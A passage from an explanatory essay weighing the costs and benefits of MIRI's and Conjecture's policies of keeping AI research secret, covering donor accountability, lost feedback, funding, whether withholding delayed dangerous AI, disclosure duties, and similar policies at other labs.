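A MIRI employee replied that MIRI had adopted closed-by-default research to avoid speeding up dangerous AI, but that this was not why it published no exhaustive list. The main reason, the employee said, was that MIRI wanted the freedom to try unusual things that each had a small chance of success, without having to justify every one in advance or defend it afterwards. MIRI did publish some lists and budget figures in some years. The employee gave examples of what earlier donations had paid for, including research papers, work on AI governance, a book, and a research push in 2020 and 2021 that had not worked out. The employee also said that donors who wanted to buy a clearly defined result should give MIRI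 less, and that MIRI did not feel entitled to anyone's money.

The employee's frank answer distinguishes MIRI's reluctance to account for its spending in detail from its secrecy. The reluctance came from how MIRI wanted to work, and would apply even to projects that contained no secrets. But after seven years of nondisclosure, a donor could easily assume that any gap in MIRI's accounts was another secret. The employee also did not explain why MIRI could not give a rough breakdown of past spending, which would leave it free to choose its next projects.

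### What other researchers lost

Soares had not worried much about failing to speed up other people's research, but Larks thought the loss was larger than Soares did. Larks thought a field grows when researchers identify interesting problems and solve them publicly, because the problems attract newcomers and the solutions bring prestige. By hiding its best work, MIRI could make alignment look unproductive and drive good people elsewhere.

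MIRI's published work gives some support for this. *Risks from Learned Optimization* prompted a lot of work elsewhere, and Larks called it excellent. Outsiders did use MIRI's ideas when they could read them, though it is unclear how much the secret research would have added, given how it ended.

The effect on feedback is harder to assess. The reader who defended MIRI regretted that people like Christiano could no longer engage with its newest work, but thought that MIRI's core researchers still talked to outsiders about as much as before. Larks suspected that secrecy had worsened MIRI's existing isolation. In 2019, two academic philosophers criticized a theory of rational choice developed at MIRI. Larks thought their objections mostly missed the point, but was convinced by their argument that MIRI's researchers had misunderstood the academic work they were criticizing. Secrecy can't have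 caused that misunderstanding, because the theory was already public, and a leading philosophy journal had recently accepted a paper on the subject by Soares and a co-author. At most, the policy gave others fewer chances to correct MIRI.

Later, a MIRI staff member answering questions about its public communications admitted that MIRI had not been very good at explaining its research. The staff member attributed this to MIRI's deliberate secrecy and the difficulty of communicating.

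### Conjecture's funders

Conjecture reported in its retrospective that it had first focused on the established funders of alignment research and had spent a few months "over-optimizing our research to be legible to funders". It had also overestimated how much a polished paper would help it raise money. Its founders thought they should have started building products earlier and put more effort into raising venture capital.

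MIRI withheld most of its work and got more money from its largest funder, whereas Conjecture prepared its public research for inspection and funders largely turned it down. MIRI had a long record and supporters who had known it for years. Conjecture was new, so funders could judge it only by what it showed them.

The two anonymous critics of 2023 reported that Conjecture had raised about $10 million in 2022, mostly from commercial investors, and that funders connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use charitable money as effectively as possible, had given it much less than it asked for. Secrecy does not seem to have been the main obstacle to funding. The critics advised against further funding mainly because of the quality of the public research and doubts about the company's leadership and governance.

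They thought secrecy made Conjecture hard to judge mainly in the case of cognitive emulation, whose details the company was withholding. They also did not count the infohazard policy as an achievement, though Conjecture had presented it as one. They considered it a fairly standard way of separating projects, like those used in hedge funds or classified research, and not evidence that the company could do good research.

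Conjecture replied that it had already been more open with funders than almost any other safety organization. In August 2022 it had discussed its strategy in a private channel with about 15 people who had money to distribute and with staff of the FTX Future Fund, a large grantmaker. It complained that these conversations had led people to see it as closed. This resembles Larks's idea of letting major donors inspect what the public cannot, but Conjecture said only that it had shared its plans, not that it had shown anyone its secret projects. The conversations did not produce a group of funders willing to vouch for the company.

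Conjecture turned to products instead. In response to the retrospective, Ben Pace warned that a product might take three to five years of concentrated effort to become clearly profitable, and that alignment research would suffer in the meantime. He said he did not know what he would do in Conjecture's place if wealthy funders such as Open Philanthropy were not interested.

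## Did withholding prevent harm, and did others follow?

The costs of secrecy would have been worth paying if it had delayed dangerous AI by long enough. For a withheld idea to have had that effect, four things must be true:

1. The idea works.
2. The people building powerful AI don't already know it.
3. They would probably use it if somebody published it.
4. They would not soon find it themselves.

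If any of these four conditions is false, withholding the idea prevented little harm. If each has a 50% chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all four are true is only one in 16. Secrecy can still make sense at those odds if the harm would be very large and keeping quiet has few downsides.

### Did the ideas work?

Soares was less sure of the danger than MIRI's rules might suggest. After Kwa described his year at MIRI, Soares pointed out that most ideas don't work and that he was not confident any particular one of his own would.

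In the conversation that Bird Concept and colleagues published, Kwa judged that the hazards were "probably not severe" because his team was stuck. That is reasonable about the team's own ideas, but Soares had kept most of his detailed ideas from the team, so its lack of success is weaker evidence about those. The failure of the 2017 programme is also ambiguous, because a method that does not make AI controllable might still contain a useful trick for training it.

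Kwa's team was mostly worried about a way of thinking, not a particular algorithm. Its members feared that if they talked to other alignment researchers, the mindset of Soares and Yudkowsky would spread through the field and reach OpenAI, where it would speed up capabilities. A reader called this an extraordinary belief and asked for evidence. Kwa pointed to MIRI's record of unusual ideas, such as logical induction, and roughly estimated a 15% chance that the mindset was useful. If it was, he thought it had a 15% chance of spreading if the team was careful, and a 50% chance if the team talked to lots of people without publishing.

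Multiplying these gives a risk of about 2% with care and 7.5% without, so the team's caution reduced the risk by about five percentage points. Earlier, when Kwa had more confidence in the methods, he would have put their usefulness at 45%, and caution would have reduced the risk by about 16 points. These figures leave out the chance that OpenAI would have come to think this way anyway. Kwa concluded that the team had lacked the evidence to justify its fear and should have shared more.

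### "Infohazardous if true"

Soares recommended the argument in *Infohazards vs Fork Hazards* (jimrandomh, 2023), a short LessWrong post that explains how someone can doubt an idea and still withhold it. jimrandomh thinks that truly hazardous information is fairly rare, and that people far more often have an idea that is either false or dangerous without knowing which.

A researcher who thinks of a new design for an AGI has a reason to keep quiet about it without finding out whether it works. Sharing a design that doesn't work spreads a mistake, which is mildly bad, while sharing one that does is dangerous. jimrandomh called such ideas "fork hazards" and suggested describing them as "infohazardous if true", so that nobody would mistake silence for a claim that the idea works. People had already made that mistake with AGI designs, which jimrandomh said nearly always fail.

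The argument is strongest for ideas whose only use is to make AI more capable, because the researcher gives up almost nothing by keeping them private. It is weaker for MIRI's kind of research, because an idea about how thinking works could be true and help alignment, and the argument leaves out that benefit. Sharing a wrong idea can also be useful, since someone may explain the mistake.

A commenter pointed out that false ideas can do harm too. Many European expeditions searched for the Northwest Passage, a sea route that did not exist in the form they hoped for, and a mistaken idea about AI could likewise lead people to try similar ideas. Another commenter replied that the failed expeditions had at least produced better maps.

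### Did others already know?

Beren Millidge, who had worked at Conjecture, doubted that most supposed secrets were secret. In *Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes* (2023), he described problems he had seen himself. People had often told him that they had a "super infohazardous" idea. When he later learned what it was, they had reinvented something that machine-learning researchers had published years before, and the evidence that it worked was very mixed.

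He thought this was a predictable mistake. Someone who considers an idea too dangerous to pursue has little reason to spend days searching the literature for it, and so never finds out that it is old. Failures are also hard to publish, so an idea that seems to be missing from the literature may be one that several doctoral students have already tried and abandoned.

Millidge did not name these ideas or say whether he had heard them at Conjecture, so nobody can check them. Conjecture's reason for hiding its use of published techniques doesn't apply here, because a researcher who has thought of an old idea but not tested it has nothing to reveal.

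### Would anyone have used the ideas?

An alignment researcher who commented on Millidge's essay thought the effect of publishing depends heavily on who publishes and how. In this researcher's view, somebody has probably already proposed any new approach AGI might need, but nobody has taken it up because it seems implausible or hasn't been shown to work. Little would happen if an unknown person proposed it again, but more might if a leader in the field promoted it in a keynote or somebody released code that beat the best existing systems.

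By this standard, Conjecture's code was more dangerous to release than MIRI's theories. Machine-learning researchers had mostly ignored logical induction, and would probably have ignored an even less finished theory from the same people. Kwa relied on a similar point when he suggested that a team could work in public until it had impressive results. One reader objected that information does not work that way, presumably because the early work would already contain much of what outsiders needed. Kwa replied that the field does not act on everything it could deduce, so it is probably most important to withhold the first impressive paper. He accepted that a way of thinking would be harder to contain than a specific result.

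Safety research may have inspired at least one capabilities project. ARC Evals, a group that tested AI models for dangerous abilities, worked on the tests described in OpenAI's published report on the risks of GPT-4. A participant in another online discussion said the report may have inspired AutoGPT, a program that lets GPT-4 pursue a goal through many steps on its own. The participant thought this had probably sped up such programs by a few weeks at most, because many other people were already building them.

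### Would others soon have found them?

How long a secret protects anyone depends on how soon somebody else has the same idea. People argued about this in the comments on Noosphere89's *The problem with infohazards as a concept* (2023), which linked to Millidge's essay. Millidge had criticized the "great man" theory of science, in which a few geniuses make most of the progress. Some commenters thought he had gone too far and used two Bell Labs inventions to explain why.

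Several groups were on the way to inventing the transistor, and the Bell Labs team worried that a university laboratory, such as Purdue's, would beat it to the patent. If the team had kept its work secret, another group would probably have invented the transistor soon afterward. Claude Shannon's theory of information, by contrast, seems to have surprised almost everyone. Most engineers had assumed that different kinds of information needed different kinds of equipment. Shannon showed that any message and the capacity of any communication channel can be measured in the same unit, the bit, and that a message will get through reliably if it fits within the channel's capacity.

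One participant doubted that Shannon had made much practical difference. Error-correcting codes, which let a computer repair a garbled message, became useful only when digital computers appeared in the 1940s, and thousands of engineers might then have found them. Another replied that Richard Hamming, who shared an office with Shannon, published the first efficient code in 1950, after centuries in which nobody had come close. That doesn't settle the matter, because Hamming began sharing the office at about the time digital computers appeared. Two of those who thought Shannon's work had mattered agreed that the transistor was different, because its inventors were solving a problem that others could already see.

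Conjecture's main worry, faster training, looks more like the transistor, since every large AI company wants it and many people are working on it. MIRI's search for concepts that would make sense of a problem most researchers did not recognize is closer to information theory. If any of MIRI's ideas worked, secrecy could have protected them for much longer. It would also have kept them from other alignment researchers for longer, since nobody else was about to discover them.

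### No documented case

The best evidence would be an idea that one of the organizations withheld and someone else later published. It would show that the idea was real and how long it stayed secret. Neither organization appears to have reported such a case. Millidge's observations come closest, but his examples are anonymous and were already public when people claimed them as secrets.

Nondisclosure rules make these cases hard to find. Conjecture told staff to hide even its use of published techniques, so an employee who saw a secret idea appear in someone else's paper was not free to say so. An organization could keep dated notes on what it withheld and, once another group published one of the ideas, report how long it had known. This would still draw some attention to the idea, but much less than publishing it first.

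The overall pace of AI doesn't show whether withholding prevented harm either. In its November 2022 retrospective, Conjecture noted that releases of more capable models were continuing "with no signs of slowing down". But nobody would expect two small groups to visibly slow a whole industry by withholding their own ideas, even if all those ideas were dangerous.

### For and against keeping quiet

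Perhaps the best argument for withholding is that alignment researchers can lose little by waiting. The alignment researcher who commented on Millidge's essay proposed asking whether capabilities researchers will find and publish an idea before AGI arrives. If they will, an alignment researcher can work on something else and use the idea once it is public. This also works well if the idea is wrong, since the researcher has wasted no time on it. Likely rediscovery usually counts against secrecy, but on this argument it limits its downside.

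A LessWrong writer went further and urged people to stop publishing ideas about AI altogether, arguing that each person who keeps quiet helps a little even if everyone else keeps publishing.

These arguments depend on researchers having other useful alignment work to do in the meantime. They are also weaker for an idea that alignment researchers need and nobody else will find, because keeping it secret could hinder those researchers more than it hinders the companies building AI.

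Millidge objected that secrecy stops people from learning whether their ideas are any good. People who say they have a dangerous idea look clever and responsible, and nobody can disprove the claim, so he expected too many such claims. Few alignment researchers test these ideas, partly because testing is tedious and colleagues may look down on capabilities work. Capabilities researchers share their results freely and get quick feedback, and Millidge thought alignment researchers could not catch up with them by sharing less.

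He also thought that a panel of trusted insiders, like the one Conjecture proposed, would not solve this, because its members would soon have too many requests to handle and most of the insights the field needed would come from outsiders. Einstein was an unknown patent clerk in 1905, and could not have made his discoveries if a few professors had kept physics to themselves.

Millidge did not want to abolish secrecy, and thought that someone who found a way to train models 100 times faster should generally not share it. But he wanted people to call an idea infohazardous only if they had strong evidence for all of the following:

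- It advances capabilities by more than a typical paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.
- It works on real systems at large scale.
- Machine-learning researchers do not already know it.
- It has no use for safety.

The alignment researcher objected to the second test by comparing today's AI systems to aeroplanes and AGI to a rocket. Early rocket parts will not make any aeroplane faster, and the first rockets will not fly at all, but inventing rocket fuel would still be a large step. The researcher thought the most hazardous AI work might be obscure theoretical neuroscience, because each piece of a full theory of the brain looks unimpressive until the others are in place.

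The fourth test seems too strict as well. A technique that helped alignment slightly and capabilities enormously would fail the test, so people would be free to publish the technique. Almost everything MIRI did was meant to help alignment, so under this test it could have withheld almost nothing. The tests suit Conjecture better because its engineers could measure whether a training method worked, although measuring this would mean doing the capabilities research they were worried about.

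### Must people disclose a secret that others know?

MadHatter (2023), in *My Mental Model of Infohazards*, took a more extreme position. MadHatter argued that two or more people cannot keep a secret forever, so the number who know it is stable only at zero, one or everyone. MadHatter also argued that nothing is very dangerous once everyone knows how it works, whereas a secret shared by only a few people protects nobody and gives those few an advantage. MadHatter concluded that anyone who suspects that another person knows a hazard has a duty to tell the world, after first warning their government.

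Steven Byrnes, another LessWrong user, asked MadHatter to apply this to an expert who finds an easy way to make deadly new viruses with ordinary equipment. MadHatter said the expert should tell the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, and wait before publishing. People who find software flaws customarily wait 90 days. Byrnes replied that the CDC had been working on pandemic prevention for decades and could not finish in 90 days, and asked what harm would come from never publishing the recipe.

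MadHatter named no harm specific to the virus and moved on to AI, fearing that governments or large companies would use a monopoly on language models to manipulate the public. By then the proposed delay had become "90 days plus or minus a few decades". MadHatter agreed that the original post had left out something very important about responsible disclosure.

In the software comparison, disclosure makes people safer when they can use the warning to protect themselves, for example by repairing a program. A faster way to train AI offers nothing to repair, and publishing it would mostly help every company train faster. MadHatter's worry about monopoly is more serious, because a company that alone knew the method could gain a lead over everyone else. But publishing would reduce that lead by speeding up its rivals.

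A duty to disclose would also make it harder for researchers to confide in each other, as MadHatter acknowledged. *Don't Share Information Exfohazardous on Others' AI-Risk Models* instead recommends withholding information that others consider exfohazardous, meaning that it would do harm if it got out, whether or not it harms the person who learns it. One commenter there warned that people might ignore a request for secrecy if they disagreed about the danger. Another thought the rule could be looser for a hazard that the listener would have discovered alone a week later, which is the fourth condition.

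### Did other organizations adopt similar policies?

In 2018 Axios reported that AI researchers were quietly considering how to respond to possible malicious uses of their work. Few of them openly copied MIRI or Conjecture. By November 2022 many people and organizations had told Conjecture that they supported its policy, but it knew of no other organization that had publicly committed to a similar one, and of one, which it did not name, that had done so privately. Publishing the policy had thus done little to bring about the formal cooperation between organizations that Conjecture hoped for.

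Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said it considered no area of research automatically safe to publish. It weighed each release's expected benefit to safety against the risk of speeding up AI, and had a formal infohazard review for difficult cases. This approach covers as wide a range of subjects as MIRI's rule, but Anthropic described no presumption that results would stay internal. A reader noted that Anthropic's procedure, unlike parts of Conjecture's, did not seem to be very public.

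Outsiders still have trouble telling what large companies withhold. In May 2026 Daniel Tan, in *Labs' unpublishable alignment science*, suggested that AI companies probably have alignment findings they can never publish because they reveal too much about how the companies train their models. This is a guess, but it fits Leahy's point that methods for controlling a model also make it more useful. A company with such a finding would have both a commercial and a safety reason to hide it.

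A company can also restrict a particular finding after reviewing it. For example, if an AI company's models found weaknesses in a widely used encryption method, the company could limit who sees the details and warn the government and the people responsible for affected systems.

The company's delay would be easier to justify than withholding research by default, because the company would have identified specific weaknesses and the people it had warned could use the time to replace the affected systems. MIRI withheld results before anyone knew whether they were dangerous, and no comparable repair would have made them safe to release.

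### Does MIRI's default still hold?

MIRI does not appear to have announced an end to the policy. A MIRI employee who mentioned it in December 2025 said only that MIRI had adopted closed-by-default research years earlier. But the policy now has much less research to cover.

MIRI (2025), a fundraising post, says technical research stopped being MIRI's main focus around 2022. In its January 2024 strategy update, MIRI said it would continue some alignment research and expand the research team to communicate better about its results. That June, Garrabrant and the rest of the agent-foundations team left to work independently, according to MIRI's newsletter. By July 2025, MIRI's *Technical Governance* page described alignment research as "a fairly small part" of its activities.

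MIRI's newer research is meant for governments, and MIRI publishes much of it. It has published papers on what tests of AI systems can and cannot establish, and on how countries could check that others were keeping to an agreement on AI. *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) reports that MIRI's governance team published six new papers for a workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning. Late in 2026, the newest posts on MIRI's blog included policy memos and an offer of 1,000 free copies of a book by Soares and Yudkowsky. Policymakers can't act on proposals that MIRI keeps to itself, so nondisclosure by default would make little sense for this work. MIRI may still apply it to whatever alignment research remains.

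MIRI still believes that some AI research is too dangerous to pursue freely. In November 2025 MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a draft international agreement that would limit the scale of AI training and restrict certain kinds of research. If countries enforced such an agreement, it would deal with the fourth condition, which MIRI's own secrecy could not, by stopping other people from finding the same ideas.
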